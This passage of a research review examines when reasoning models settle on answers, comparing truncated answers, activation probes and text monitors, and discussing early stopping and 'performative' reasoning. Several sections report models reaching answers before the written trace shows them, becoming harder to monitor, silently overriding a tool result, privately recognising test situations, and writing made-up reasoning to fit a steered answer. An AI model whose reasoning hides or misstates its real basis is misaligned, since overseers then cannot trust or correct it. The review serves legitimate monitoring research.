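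Their analysis of individual sentences is more convincing. Other language models marked each point where the text switched between leaning towards refusal and leaning towards compliance. Only 15% to 34% of traces contained such a turn. The researchers sampled 100 responses from just before each turn and 100 from just after. About three quarters of the turns came when at least 95% of the responses already agreed, and 71% to 92% had no detectable effect on the decision. The rest nearly always moved the decision in the direction the text suggested.

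Compared with answering at once, reasoning changed the majority decision on 3% to 30% of requests, depending on the model and the type of request. Many of the other requests may have been clear enough to need no deliberation. These results and those on tool selection suggest that models often choose between a few familiar options while reading the prompt. Such a choice may need few sequential steps, which would fit the limits on computation in a single pass.

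### Stopping sooner and concluding sooner

The position of the commitment boundary varied mainly with the model. Gemma 4 often reached it after 13% to 23% of its reasoning tokens, and gpt-oss-20b after 43% to 68%. These percentages depend on how long a model continues after reaching its answer as well as on when it reaches it, so Gemma did not necessarily conclude sooner. If both models reached an answer after 300 tokens, and Gemma then checked it for 1,700 tokens while gpt-oss-20b checked for 200, their boundaries would be at 15% and 60%.

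*Shorter Reasoning, Earlier Answers?* (Carlon, Ginis and Algaba, 2026) avoids this problem by comparing two runs on the same question after the same number of tokens. The gpt-oss models have low, medium and high effort settings. The researchers let a low- or medium-effort run finish, cut the high-effort run at the same length, and took an answer from each. The lower-effort answers were 14.5 to 26.3 percentage points more accurate.

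This large difference is between runs that had finished and runs that were mostly still in progress, so it may not mean that lower effort leads the model to its conclusion sooner. Carlon and colleagues therefore compared all the runs at 512 tokens and split the pairs by which runs had finished. Pairs in which only the lower-effort run had finished contributed 3.4 to 15.8 points to the lead for lower effort, while pairs in which both runs were still reasoning contributed between −1.0 and 3.2 points. Most of the lead at 512 tokens came from stopping sooner, with little sign that the unfinished lower-effort reasoning was any further along.

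Instructing Qwen3-14B to be concise and produce a usable answer early raised its accuracy at 512 tokens from 59.7% to 63.5% on 500 MMLU-Pro questions. Part of this gain came from runs that finished earlier, but in the 2,476 pairs where neither run had finished, accuracy was still 2.7 points higher with the instruction (95% confidence interval 0.6 to 5.0). This is modest evidence that a prompt can make a model reach its conclusion earlier. By 2,048 tokens, the overall gain was too small to distinguish from chance. A prompt that stated a token limit and asked for concision shortened traces by 12% to 17% but did not consistently improve accuracy at equal length.

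The model was also more certain of its wrong answers in finished runs. It gave the correct option a probability below 1 in 10,000 in 21% to 36% of the completed lower-effort runs, compared with 0.2% to 11.7% of the high-effort runs cut at the same length.

### Early stopping as a test of commitment

If a model has really committed to an answer, an operator can stop it there and lose nothing. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* tests this with an activation probe that predicts, after each sentence, whether the current truncated answer matches the final one. The program stops the model when the probe is confident enough. For comparison, another rule stops it at random. These are some of the results for Qwen3-4B, with a separate probe for each task:

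| Task | Stopping rule | Reasoning tokens saved | Accuracy lost (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | Probe | 483 (38%) | 1.4 |
| Multiple choice | Random | 513 (40%) | 4.5 |
| Multiple choice | No reasoning | 1,283 (100%) | 14.6 |
| Mathematics | Probe | 836 (41%) | 2.6 |
| Mathematics | Random | 952 (47%) | 21.8 |
| Mathematics | No reasoning | 2,030 (100%) | 60.3 |

The probe does much better than random stopping, so the hidden states contain usable information about whether the answer has settled. The percentages for mathematics are consistent with a test set of 78 questions, in which case the 2.6-point loss would be two questions. The loss grows quickly as more tokens are saved, reaching 9.0 points in mathematics at 1,064 tokens. In the paper's detailed results, a single probe trained on all four tasks lost 19.2 points when it saved 1,048 tokens, but the main text gives a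 loss of roughly 4%.

In most of the multiple-choice traces, the truncated answer never changed, but leaving out the reasoning still lowered the score by 14.6 points. An operator who cannot tell in advance which answers will change has to let the model reason on every question or accept that loss.

The probes in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* read the hidden states of recent sentences and predict whether the model has no clear answer, an intermediate guess or its final answer. On MATH-500, stopping gpt-oss-20b at the first prediction of a final answer saved 39% of the tokens and preserved 89% of the accuracy achieved with full traces. Waiting for five such predictions in a row saved 26% of the tokens and preserved 98% of the accuracy. A probe trained only on MATH-500 also worked on other tests, but on logic puzzles accuracy fell from 97% to 86% for a saving of just 6%. The paper calls the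 loss from early stopping negligible, which understates the loss on those puzzles. Its detection rates for Gemma on MATH-500 are also inconsistent, at 62% in the main results and 95% in an appendix for the probe that the researchers selected.

Accuracy is a lenient test of commitment. Han and colleagues found that cutting traces short corrected some wrong answers, and such gains can hide the loss of correct ones. A stricter test compares each early answer with the one the model reaches if it continues. When Carlon and colleagues let a Qwen model continue from prefixes with wrong truncated answers, 26.5% to 38.2% of the long continuations ended on the correct answer, and 35.8% to 55.8% kept the original wrong one.

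## When the written reasoning lags behind the model's answer

A truncated answer may stop changing long before the trace ends. Someone reading the trace might be able to predict the conclusion just as early, or might not be able to until the last paragraph. To find out which, researchers compare three predictions of the final answer from the same prefix: the truncated answer, an activation probe's prediction, and a text monitor's prediction from the words alone. If the truncated answer and the probe identify the final answer well before the monitor does, the written reasoning lags behind.

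In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) made this comparison on gpt-oss-120b and the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1. They call reasoning performative when a model is already strongly confident in its final answer but keeps generating tokens that do not reveal this. Goodfire, the interpretability company where most of them work, adds in a summary of the paper, also titled *Reasoning Theater*, that calling reasoning performative does not mean accusing the model of deception.

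### Three readings of one prefix

The questions all had four options and came from GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of MMLU with 5,280 usable questions. The researchers split each trace into paragraphs and recorded the probabilities of the four letters for each truncated answer. The monitor, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, received the question and the partial trace, then named the option the model seemed likely to choose or replied "N/A".

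The probe was an attention probe, which combines the hidden states from every position in the prefix. In its simplest form, for hidden states h_1, …, h_t at one layer, it computes

w_i = exp(q·h_i) / Σ_j exp(q·h_j)

s_a = Σ_i w_i (v_a·h_i)

where w_i is the weight on position i and s_a is the score for option a. Training sets the vector q, which picks out useful positions, and one vector v_a per option. A softmax then turns the scores into probabilities.

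The researchers trained one probe per layer on MMLU-Redux to predict the model's own final answer, whether right or wrong. They trained on prefixes of random length so that the probes could not rely on the end of the trace, where the answer is usually written out. They then tested the probes on 528 other MMLU-Redux questions and applied them unchanged to GPQA Diamond.

On MMLU-Redux, the probes and truncated answers were highly accurate from the start of the trace, and the monitor's accuracy caught up later. On GPQA Diamond, all three started much lower and rose together. To summarise these patterns, Boppana and colleagues smoothed the accuracy curves and averaged the difference between their slopes across twentieths of the trace.

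| Model and test | Probe against monitor | Truncated answer against monitor |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU-Redux | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| gpt-oss-120b, MMLU-Redux | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| gpt-oss-120b, GPQA Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

This number measures how quickly the monitor catches up with the probe, which is slightly different from how far behind it is. If the probe's accuracy rises steadily from 0.85 to 0.98 and the monitor's from 0.30 to 0.95, the probe's lead shrinks from 0.55 to 0.03 and the measure is 0.52 (with slopes taken per full trace). If the probe stayed at 0.90 and the monitor at 0.30 throughout, the measure would be 0, even though the text would never have revealed the answer. The accuracy curves are therefore better evidence of a lag than the measure alone.

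The contrast between the tests is very large for R1 but only about twofold for gpt-oss-120b. Truncated answers, which need no training, show the same contrast, so the R1 probe's poorer performance on GPQA Diamond (67.8% average accuracy, compared with 88.0% on MMLU-Redux) is not enough to explain it.

### One position or many

Boppana and colleagues also trained linear probes that read the hidden state of a single token. The best linear probe for R1 was right 31.85% of the time on MMLU-Redux, where guessing would give about 25%. A probe would get this accuracy if about one position in eleven revealed the answer perfectly and the others revealed nothing. The attention probe does much better because it can give most of the weight to the positions that reveal the answer.

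The ICML 2026 work on probe trajectories found a similar difference with other targets. Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring the Internal Monologue*, trained probes to predict whether a response would be harmful. Across seven models and four kinds of training data, probes on the last token had an average AUC of 0.72. Taking the maximum of each feature over all positions raised it to 0.925, and taking the average raised it to 0.913. The last-token reading also moved by 0.26 on average from one token to the next, on a scale from 0 to 1. (In the conference abstract, average pooling had collapsed to near-random performance, so the evidence for pooling in general is firmer than the evidence for any one kind.)

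A probe can work on a single token position if the researcher chooses the position well, but a single linear rule fails across every token in a long trace. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, in *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought*, predicted answers with linear probes on the last token before the reasoning begins. Sun and colleagues predicted correctness with probes that also used single vectors, always taken at the boundary between steps.

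At most tokens, the hidden state at the last position may reflect the next word more than the conclusion. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) tested this in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, using synthetic puzzles in which several named candidates could be the answer. They took the hidden state just before Qwen3.5-4B first mentioned a wrong candidate, in traces that had not yet named the right one. A probe trained to predict the next candidate mentioned was right 96.6% of the time. A probe trained on the same hidden states to predict the final answer was right 22.1% of the time, compared with 18.6% by chance.

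They then replaced the hidden state at one layer just before a candidate's name with the state from just before a different name. The model wrote the different name in 70% of cases, but its eventual answer changed in only 0.5%, compared with 0.3% without the swap. They treat this experiment as exploratory, and later layers need that vector to produce the next word. Even so, the result fits poorly with a literal reading of the travel picture, because a large move of the current vector changed what the model wrote next but had almost no effect on its eventual answer.

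The model has a definite state at each prefix, but that state is spread over many positions, and attention can retrieve earlier results. A path through the last-position vectors could therefore change direction sharply while the conclusion stays fixed. Pooling produces a steadier path, partly because successive prefixes overlap. If the pooling is an average, each new token also changes it less as the trace gets longer. The probe's training determines what the pooled point summarizes, so the pooled path reflects that training as well as the model's state.

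### Model size and second thoughts

Probes decoded the answer more accurately from larger models. On MMLU-Redux, the best probe's average accuracy was 55.4% for a distilled R1 model with 1.5 billion parameters, 64.5% for 7 billion, 71.8% for 14 billion and 73.4% for 32 billion, compared with 88.0% for the full R1. The answer could be decoded early in the full model, but in the three larger distilled models, accuracy stayed flat until late and then rose. Boppana and colleagues suggest that a large model can often recall an answer that a small one has to work out.

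This is plausible, but size is not the only difference. The small models are Qwen models trained to imitate R1's output. Most of the 14-billion-parameter model's probes failed to decode the answer at all, which the researchers say may be due to unstable training. Some of the apparent effect of size could therefore come from how well the probes trained.

Next, the researchers had Gemini label the points where a trace backtracks, reconsiders or reports a sudden insight. If these were only performative, they should be just as common when the model is already certain. The researchers called a trace highly confident if the probe's confidence stayed at 90% or higher throughout, as it did in 215 of 522 R1 traces on MMLU-Redux.

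| Model | Such points per step, highly confident traces | Such points per step, other traces |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.020 | 0.045 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.053 | 0.096 |

According to the paper's abstract, these points occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts in belief. The table does not support this, because confident traces still had about half as many per step. Easy questions could also produce both high confidence and few second thoughts, without either causing the other.

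The timing was even less clear. The researchers looked for changes of at least 20 percentage points in the leading option's probability, then checked whether the model reconsidered within the next ten steps. R1 reconsidered about twice as often after such a shift on MMLU-Redux, but not on GPQA Diamond. gpt-oss-120b showed yet another pattern, and the results changed with the window and the threshold.

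The trace and the probe matched closely on a question about what a print statement outputs in Python 3. At first, the probe's top answer was option B, which would be right in Python 2, and its confidence rose to 90%. At step 38, the trace began to cover the difference between the two versions, and the probe switched to option C at about the same time.

### What early stopping loses

Because the probe predicts an answer by itself, an operator can stop the model once the probe is confident and use the probe's prediction. With a threshold of 95%, Goodfire reports these results:

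| Model and test | Tokens saved (%) | Accuracy, as share of full-trace accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU-Redux | 67.7 | 96.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA Diamond | 33.4 | 100.8 |
| gpt-oss-120b, MMLU-Redux | 61.3 | 94.9 |
| gpt-oss-120b, GPQA Diamond | 26.1 | 98.2 |

The 100.8% figure probably reflects one extra correct answer, since the GPQA Diamond test used only 157 questions. At a threshold of 80%, R1 saved half its tokens on GPQA Diamond and kept 97% of its accuracy. The paper's abstract gives savings of up to 80% on MMLU-Redux, but the body reports 68%.

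On MMLU-Redux, stopping there made R1 lose about one correct answer in thirty, net of any it gained. Some of these losses may be due to errors by the probe. In other cases, the reasoning that looked superfluous may have been about to correct a mistake, in which case it was not "performative".

### What counts as performative

A model may already have the right answer and keep reasoning to check it. The truncated answer and the probe's prediction then stay the same throughout, while the text reads as if the question were still open. By Boppana and colleagues' definition, this reasoning is performative unless the model writes down which answer it is checking. But checking is useful because it might reveal an error. If a model is 95% sure of its answers, and checking catches half of its errors, the check leaves the answer unchanged in at least 39 cases out of 40 but is still worth doing for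 an important question. Goodfire also notes that continuing to reason even when confident can be rational for the sake of accuracy.

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, tried to determine whether such text helps the model reach its answer. For nine open models and seven tests, they used the logit lens after each step to estimate the probability of the correct answer, and counted the model as committed if that probability passed 0.3. They then checked whether the correct answer had appeared in the text. The two measures agreed at 61.9% of steps. Of the mismatches they detected, 58.0% were steps they call confabulated, in which the probability hardly changed.

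They report that the committed answer never changed during a confabulated step, but this is nearly true by definition. The definition also doesn't distinguish a model that has reached an answer without writing it from one that has written the answer while the logit lens still gives that answer a low probability, perhaps because the next word is "So". Because the method tracks only the correct answer, it counts a model that has settled on a wrong answer as undecided.

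Their experiments on the text are more informative. Replacing the text of purely confabulated steps changed accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points, within the noise, while replacing neighbouring or random steps hurt accuracy more. Cutting a trace at a confabulated step also gave 7.8 points higher accuracy than cutting it at a random step, but this could be because confabulated steps come later, when more of the reasoning is done. Together, the experiments suggest that much of this text is unnecessary on average, though a few checks may still matter.

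The word "theatre" fits better when a model only appears to deliberate. In one of Boppana and colleagues' examples, R1 answers a question about the meaning of "New World Order". The probe's confidence in option B is over 90% from the first step and never changes, but in the trace the model writes that it needs to recall the term and then goes through all four options three times. This looks like theatre, although a stable probe alone can't establish that the repetitions were useless. To show that, the researchers would also have to remove or alter the repetitions and find that the answer stays the same.

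Steering experiments provide some evidence that a model can generate reasoning to fit an answer it already encodes. The forum post *Post hoc reasoning in chain of thought* describes experiments on Gemma-2 9B in which changing the answer the model encoded before it began reasoning changed both the reasoning and the final answer. When the model was steered towards a wrong answer, its reasoning sometimes included made-up facts that supported that answer. Reasoning that follows from the answer is a more serious problem for an overseer than a few redundant paragraphs.

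The lag may also come from the monitor. Gemini was instructed not to solve the question, to treat a discussion of the options as neutral, and to reply "N/A" rather than guess too early. If a trace slightly favours B, the monitor may therefore abstain, whereas the probe always outputs its top option and is counted as correct if that option matches the model's final answer. If abstentions count as misses, the measured lag includes delay caused by the monitor's instructions as well as by information missing from the text.

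The monitor's caution cannot fully explain the gap on MMLU-Redux, because the same monitor kept pace with R1 on GPQA Diamond. But the size of the gap depends on the instructions. It would be fairer to ask the monitor for a probability for each option, or to train a text classifier on the same final answers as the probe. *Why2Speak* (2026), which studies models that choose between acting and abstaining, includes a text baseline of this kind, with an AUC of 0.631. Through the first three quarters of the reasoning, probes on the hidden states scored 0.64 to 0.68, statistically no better than the text, so the hidden states gave no detectable advance notice of the decision on that task. At the end of the reasoning, the probes scored 0.976.

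### What agreement between the readings supports

The stopping suffix can affect a truncated answer, but a probe reads the hidden states without adding text. When both methods give the same answer early, the suffix alone is unlikely to explain the result. The agreement also shows that the hidden states contain the information and that the model can use it to answer.

Agreement between a probe and the truncated answer is weaker evidence when both usually match the final answer. If each matches it at 90% of prefixes, they must agree with each other at no fewer than 80%, wherever their errors fall. The informative prefixes are those where the truncated answer differs from the final one. There, a probe that tracks the model's current answer should match the truncated answer, while one that predicts the final answer should match that instead.

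Boppana and colleagues trained their probes to predict the model's final answer. A probe trained on thousands of questions and their final answers may learn that a certain kind of question usually ends in a certain kind of answer. It could then predict the answer correctly before the model has settled on one. A control probe trained on random labels scored only 28.2%, but random labels also remove any connection between the question and the answer, so the control can't rule out that the original probes used this connection.

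Han, Kim and Jeon have better evidence that such a probe predicts the model's answer rather than the correct one. They trained attention probes on Qwen3-8B's reasoning about some MMLU questions and tested them on others. On the 102 questions that the model got wrong, the probe gave the model's answer 79.8% of the time and the correct answer 11.5% of the time. A probe that solved the questions itself would favour the correct answer. The final answer was also readable before the trace had mentioned any option letter. It was easier to read than the next letter to be mentioned, which is the reverse of the result on the synthetic puzzles. The two experiments differ in model, task, positions and probe type, so the cause of the reversal is unknown.

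One replication attempt, on a distilled R1 model with 7 billion parameters, failed to find that a probe could read the answer early. A quarter of the way through the model's reasoning, the probe was right 29.4% of the time, compared with 26.7% for always choosing the most common answer letter. The probe pooled only the last 64 tokens, so it may have missed an answer stored further back. Boppana and colleagues' own probes for a model of this size also improved mainly towards the end of the reasoning.

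Some studies build in agreement between probes and truncated answers. *Drop the Act* (2026) trains its probes on labels from truncated answers, then uses the probes to train models to write fewer performative steps. The probes predict the result of truncation from hidden states with little compute, at AUCs of 0.92 to 0.99, but these scores don't independently confirm that the truncated answer was the model's conclusion.

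Interventions can provide stronger evidence, but they have their own difficulties. Li, Yang and colleagues removed the direction corresponding to the answer token from the hidden states. In a test of 20 questions, this changed whether the answer was correct in up to 55% of cases, the largest effect they found, and they reported the strongest of several doses. The same direction helps the model write the answer, so removing it could damage the output without undoing a decision. Han, Kim and Jeon tried to steer the final answer, but none of 400 answers changed. They draw no conclusion because the method had failed its own check.

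### The shape of a probe's readings

Chrabąszcz and colleagues run a pooled probe at every token and treat the series of probabilities as a probe trajectory. They train a second classifier on features of the series, such as its trend, fluctuation and final value. They predict harmful responses and mathematical errors, so the trajectory tracks the risk of those outcomes and does not show which answer is forming.

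The experiments covered 112 combinations of model, training data and test for harmfulness. In the 34 where the ordinary pooled probe had an AUC below 0.70, using the trajectory raised the AUC by 0.217 on average. This overstates what the shape of the trajectory contributes, because some of the ordinary probes were worse than chance. On Aegis, a safety dataset, the probe for a Gemma 4 model with 12 billion parameters scored 0.307, and reversing its predictions would have given 0.693. The trajectory classifier scored 0.802. It learns from labelled examples, so it can make that reversal itself, and only the remaining 0.109 of the improvement clearly needs another explanation.

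Harmful responses became easier to predict as the trace went on, and the most useful features described where the trajectory settled. Mathematical errors were almost as predictable from the first 5% of the trace as from all of it, and the most useful features described fluctuations in the trajectory. Chrabąszcz and colleagues interpret this as instability that appears immediately. But their classifier also receives the probe's readings from the prompt, so it may mainly recognise difficult problems. For most of the models, the classifier also transferred poorly from one mathematics dataset to the other.

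In 3% to 12% of cases, the reasoning looked safe but the response was harmful. An overseer most needs something other than the text in these cases. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of harmless responses, both the ordinary probe and the trajectory classifier caught roughly 40% of these cases, which makes them useful only as an extra safeguard.

### Readings on the laboratories' own models

All three readings seem to have been compared at the same prefixes only in open models, but AI companies have published related measurements. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI measured how well models solve problems without written reasoning and how far they can control what their reasoning looks like. Models that predict text better tend to solve more problems without written reasoning. The researchers call both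 measures imperfect proxies, but they expect models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more capable.

Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the reasoning. He also cites OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. A model that can solve a problem without writing could also reach an answer before its written reasoning does, but we can't infer from this ability how often that happens.

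In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic trained one model to describe a hidden state in words and another to reconstruct the hidden state from the description. When Anthropic audited its model Claude Opus 4.6, these descriptions showed that the hidden states sometimes represented the situation as a test when the model's output did not mention one.

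The blog post *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* recounts a case from this work that comes close to this kind of lag. Opus 4.6 had a problem whose answer was 491 and a code tool that returned 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. According to the description of its hidden state at that token, it had worked out the answer beforehand and was relying on that result instead of the tool's. A separate analysis of the model's internal features supported this. The description is weaker evidence than that analysis because, as *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out, the training rewards descriptions for allowing the hidden state to be reconstructed, not for explaining why the model gave its answer.

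## Whether a truncated answer reveals the state or changes it

The argument's fourth premise is that a truncated answer shows where the model stands at a prefix. But the model gives that answer only after a stopping suffix. If x is the prefix, s the suffix and a an answer, the method measures

p(a | x, s)

The state at x determines this probability for every possible suffix and every way the model might have continued reasoning, but a truncated answer samples it for only one suffix.

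Later tokens never alter earlier hidden states, so the test does not change the state at x. The answer may still not reveal that state, because the model might keep reasoning, copy a number from the text, follow a hint in the suffix, or solve the problem from the question alone.

### Models that keep reasoning

Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, interrupted Qwen3-8B, gpt-oss-20b and Magistral Small 1.2 at five points between 10% and 90% of each trace. They inserted either the closing marker alone or the marker and the opening of the answer format. Accuracy mostly rose with later cuts. But after early cuts on hard mathematics and programming problems, the models often wrote much longer answers than after full reasoning, sometimes ten times as long, because they kept reasoning inside the answer. Wu and colleagues call this reasoning leakage.

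In mathematics, opening a box for the answer shortened the replies and lowered accuracy, as we would expect if some correct answers depended on reasoning that leaked into the reply. In programming, opening a code block made little difference, because the models kept reasoning in the code comments. The system prompt had warned the models that a user might interrupt, so they may behave differently without that warning.

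In another condition, the researchers told the models that the user had limited time but let them continue reasoning. On hard tasks, Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b sometimes closed their reasoning almost at once, and accuracy fell by up to 30%. The researchers call this panic. The suffix that Ballon and colleagues use for Qwen3 models also mentions limited time, but the closing marker follows immediately, so the model has no further reasoning to cut short.

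Koh, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *‹/think› Doesn't Stop Reasoning*, counted how often a model wrote a second closing marker after the one they had inserted, which suggests that it had resumed reasoning. They chose the cuts with two existing rules. One stops the model when it is confident in its truncated answer, and the other when successive truncated answers agree. These are the averages over five tests:

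| Model | Second marker, confidence rule (%) | Second marker, agreement rule (%) |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | 1.3 | 2.8 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 16.3 | 28.4 |
| QwQ-32B | 33.9 | 22.8 |

No model wrote a second marker when it had ended its reasoning on its own. On MATH-500, R1-Distill-Qwen-14B rarely wrote one when the cut removed less than a fifth of the reasoning, but did so about 40% of the time when the cut removed more than nine tenths. This is a problem for answer trajectories because the earliest prefixes are the most affected. If the model can finish its reasoning in the reply, the conclusion will seem to form earlier than it did.

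The extra reasoning was often useful. When Koh and colleagues made the model pay more attention to the inserted marker, most of the resumed reasoning disappeared. On the 99 MATH-500 traces where the model had resumed reasoning, accuracy fell from 91.9% to 79.8%, a loss of twelve questions. Accuracy rose slightly on the other traces, so the change did not reduce accuracy in general. Counting second markers also misses some resumed reasoning. When the researchers prevented R1-Distill-Qwen-14B from writing a second marker, its average reply grew from 1,252 to 2,189 tokens.

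A better suffix solves most of this problem. For the same model, putting a phrase just before the marker to announce the answer reduced the rate of second markers from 16.3% to 0.1%. Opening a box after the marker reduced it to 1.6%. Accuracy rose by about one percentage point in both cases. Ballon et al. and Boppana et al. record only one token, where the option letter belongs, which leaves no room for more reasoning.

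The drawback is that a truncated answer measures only what the model can answer without writing another step. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* acknowledges that its suffix is a "soft intervention" on a model that might have kept reasoning, and limits its conclusions to the answer the model would give if forced.

### Copying the last answer written

Once a trace contains an answer, the model can simply repeat it. Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, measured this tendency on complete worked solutions to GSM8K problems, which end with a line such as "The answer is 24". Corrupting the last third of each solution lowered Qwen 2.5-3B's accuracy from 97% to 21%. With the answer line already removed, the same treatment lowered it only from 96% to 92%. Most of the damage in the original test therefore came from changing the answer line. (The paper describes this as a 19-fold difference on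 matched questions, although its tables suggest 100 questions in one case and 300 in the other.)

Garcia then combined correct and incorrect reasoning with correct and incorrect answer lines.

| Reasoning | Answer line | Qwen 2.5-3B, correct (%) | Qwen3-8B, correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | 100 | 100 |
| Incorrect | Correct | 95 | 98.7 |
| Correct | Incorrect | 40 | 35.3 |
| Incorrect | Incorrect | 2 | 4.7 |

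The answer line mattered far more than the reasoning above it, even though the smaller model could use the reasoning. In a separate test, it solved 58% of the problems when given the reasoning without an answer line, compared with 6% from the question alone. When Garcia added a wrong answer line to the same solutions, the model gave the wrong answer 87% of the time. The wrong answer's position also mattered. Qwen 2.5-7B followed it in 59% of cases when it was the last line, but in only 2% when it was in a header above the question.

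Larger models were generally less likely to follow a wrong line. With the same format and 100 questions each, Qwen 2.5-7B followed 59% of the wrong lines, the 14-billion-parameter version 6%, and the 32-billion one 1%. The larger two also solved 27% and 30% of the problems from the question alone, so they may have been better able to notice the error. Other factors matter too, since Qwen3-14B followed the wrong line 48% of the time. Garcia tested no model above 32 billion parameters, which leaves out DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b.

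In these experiments the models read finished solutions. Garcia also had two models write their own solutions to 200 problems and stopped them after each step. The steps clearly helped the models reach the correct answer. Qwen 2.5-3B was right 1.5% of the time with no steps, 2% after one, 14% after two, 27% after three and 56% after the whole solution. Of the solutions that ended correctly, only 3.5% already gave the correct answer after the first step for Qwen 2.5-3B, and 4.1% for Qwen 2.5-7B.

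This does not show that models in general arrive at their answers late. The measure covers only the first step and only correct answers, so it would miss an answer that was fixed halfway through or a wrong answer that was fixed at the start. Both models are ordinary chat models writing short solutions, and the larger one did worse overall, at 49%, which suggests that something in the format lowered its score.

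Before an answer appears in the trace, there is no answer line to copy, so truncation avoids the problem that Garcia found in corrupted solutions. After that, the truncated answer may only repeat the latest candidate. In long traces, the model often proposes a candidate, questions it and moves on. A small model stopped just after a wrong candidate will probably repeat it, even if its next sentence would have corrected it. The repeated answer is not entirely misleading when the model wrote the candidate itself, but an overseer learns little from it that isn't already in the text.

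Other evidence suggests that models don't need to copy a stated answer. In *What Does Chain-of-Thought Contribute at Probe Time?*, Wang and Wei (2026) gave Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 models complete solutions to multiple-choice questions, with every sentence that declared an answer deleted. Accuracy did not change detectably on two tests and fell by about half a point on the third. Deleting more and more text from the end lowered accuracy steadily, without the sudden drop we would expect if accuracy depended entirely on a final conclusion. When Wang and Wei replaced words from the correct option with words from a wrong one, the models chose that wrong option only 6% to 8% of the time.

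These findings are compatible with Garcia's. Wang and Wei removed answer declarations without substituting false ones, so they show that a model can work without a stated answer. Garcia shows that smaller models follow a stated answer when there is one.

### Suffixes that favour an answer

Mo, Zhao and Geng (2026), in *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning*, asked for an answer at 46,360 points in mathematical traces from R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and Qwen3-8B, using two differently worded suffixes at each point. The two answers differed 54% of the time in the first tenth of a trace and 16% of the time in the final third. If the model had already settled on an answer, even a wrong one, both suffixes should usually have produced it. Mo and colleagues conclude that early answers are often placeholders, produced because the suffix requires an answer.

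This casts doubt on the common practice of checking a suffix by comparing its average accuracy with another's. Ballon and colleagues' two suffixes gave similar accuracy, but so did Mo and colleagues' two, which differed by 0.9 percentage points overall. Two suffixes can be right equally often and still disagree at most early prefixes. Disagreement is probably rarer when there are only a few options to choose from, but comparing averages can't confirm this.

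The 54% may also overstate the effect of wording, because it counts only the top answer. When two candidates are nearly tied, a tiny shift in their probabilities can change which one comes first.

Cheng, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *SABER*, turn suffix bias into a test. At the same prefix, they use a neutral suffix that sums up and opens a box for the answer, and an adversarial one stating that the previous reasoning was wrong and giving room for a corrected answer. They sample k answers with each and measure the overlap:

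SC = Σ_a min(f_n(a), f_a(a)) / Σ_a max(f_n(a), f_a(a))

where f_n(a) and f_a(a) are the numbers of times that answer a appears with the neutral and the adversarial suffix. If the neutral suffix gives 12, 12, 12 and 18, and the adversarial one gives 12, 12, 18 and 18, the overlap is (2 + 1) / (3 + 2) = 0.6.

On a set of olympiad problems, the two suffixes led to the same answer more often later in correct traces, while the answers from incorrect traces remained unstable to the end. If an answer stays the same even when a suffix labels it wrong, the suffix probably didn't produce it. But both suffixes open a box, so the test would miss a bias caused by the box, such as the one that pushed Qwen3-8B towards option A.

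Cheng, Xiang and colleagues also combined this overlap with a comparison of confidence to make a rule for stopping models early. With this rule, models used 30% to 40% fewer tokens than with full reasoning and were slightly more accurate. The gain in accuracy may not be real, because the main scores for school arithmetic and the olympiad problems match different settings of the rule, and each setting was the most accurate of the three tried on that test.

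No suffix is completely neutral, because models respond strongly to text inside their own reasoning. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026), over 99% of models' ordinary responses included certain items, and inserting hints into the reasoning trace lowered that rate by 73 to 92 percentage points. A stopping suffix doesn't contain an answer, so it should have a much weaker effect, but a researcher has to measure that effect before ruling it out.

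### What the question supplies, and what happens after the cut

A truncated answer may not depend on the reasoning before it. Liu and Wang found that on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions that people typed into Google, answers most often stopped changing after almost no reasoning. On GSM8K and MATH-500 this typically happened about 80% of the way through, and on GPQA and AIME about 90%. An answer based on the question alone still reveals something about the model's state, since the question is part of every prefix, but it gives no evidence that the reasoning led the model to that state.

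The remedy is to compare against an answer taken with an empty trace and the same suffix, but this baseline fails if the model reasons in its reply. When Koh and colleagues made QwQ-32B skip its reasoning, it wrote another closing marker in 60.3% of cases and used an average of 4,794 tokens per reply. Its accuracy was 79.7%, close to the 83.1% with full reasoning, so accuracy alone would suggest that the model hardly needed to reason.

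The model may also work out the answer after the cut. In the pizza example, it might add 32 and 16 only when the suffix prompts it for a total. How much it can compute at this stage depends on the length of the reply. Like a row of dots, the suffix adds no depth, so in a one-token answer the model can add two numbers but can't carry out a long series of steps that each depend on the last. It could do that in a reply of several thousand tokens.

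Wang and Wei provide some evidence that models assemble an answer from the text when asked. In one of their settings, shuffling a solution's sentences lowered accuracy only from 84.2% to 83.5%, so the model evidently didn't have to follow the steps in order. Whether the model had already combined the facts or combined them on request makes no difference to an operator who wants to stop early, but it does matter for determining when the model reached a conclusion. An activation probe has an advantage there because it reads hidden states from before the suffix.

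### Many states, one answer

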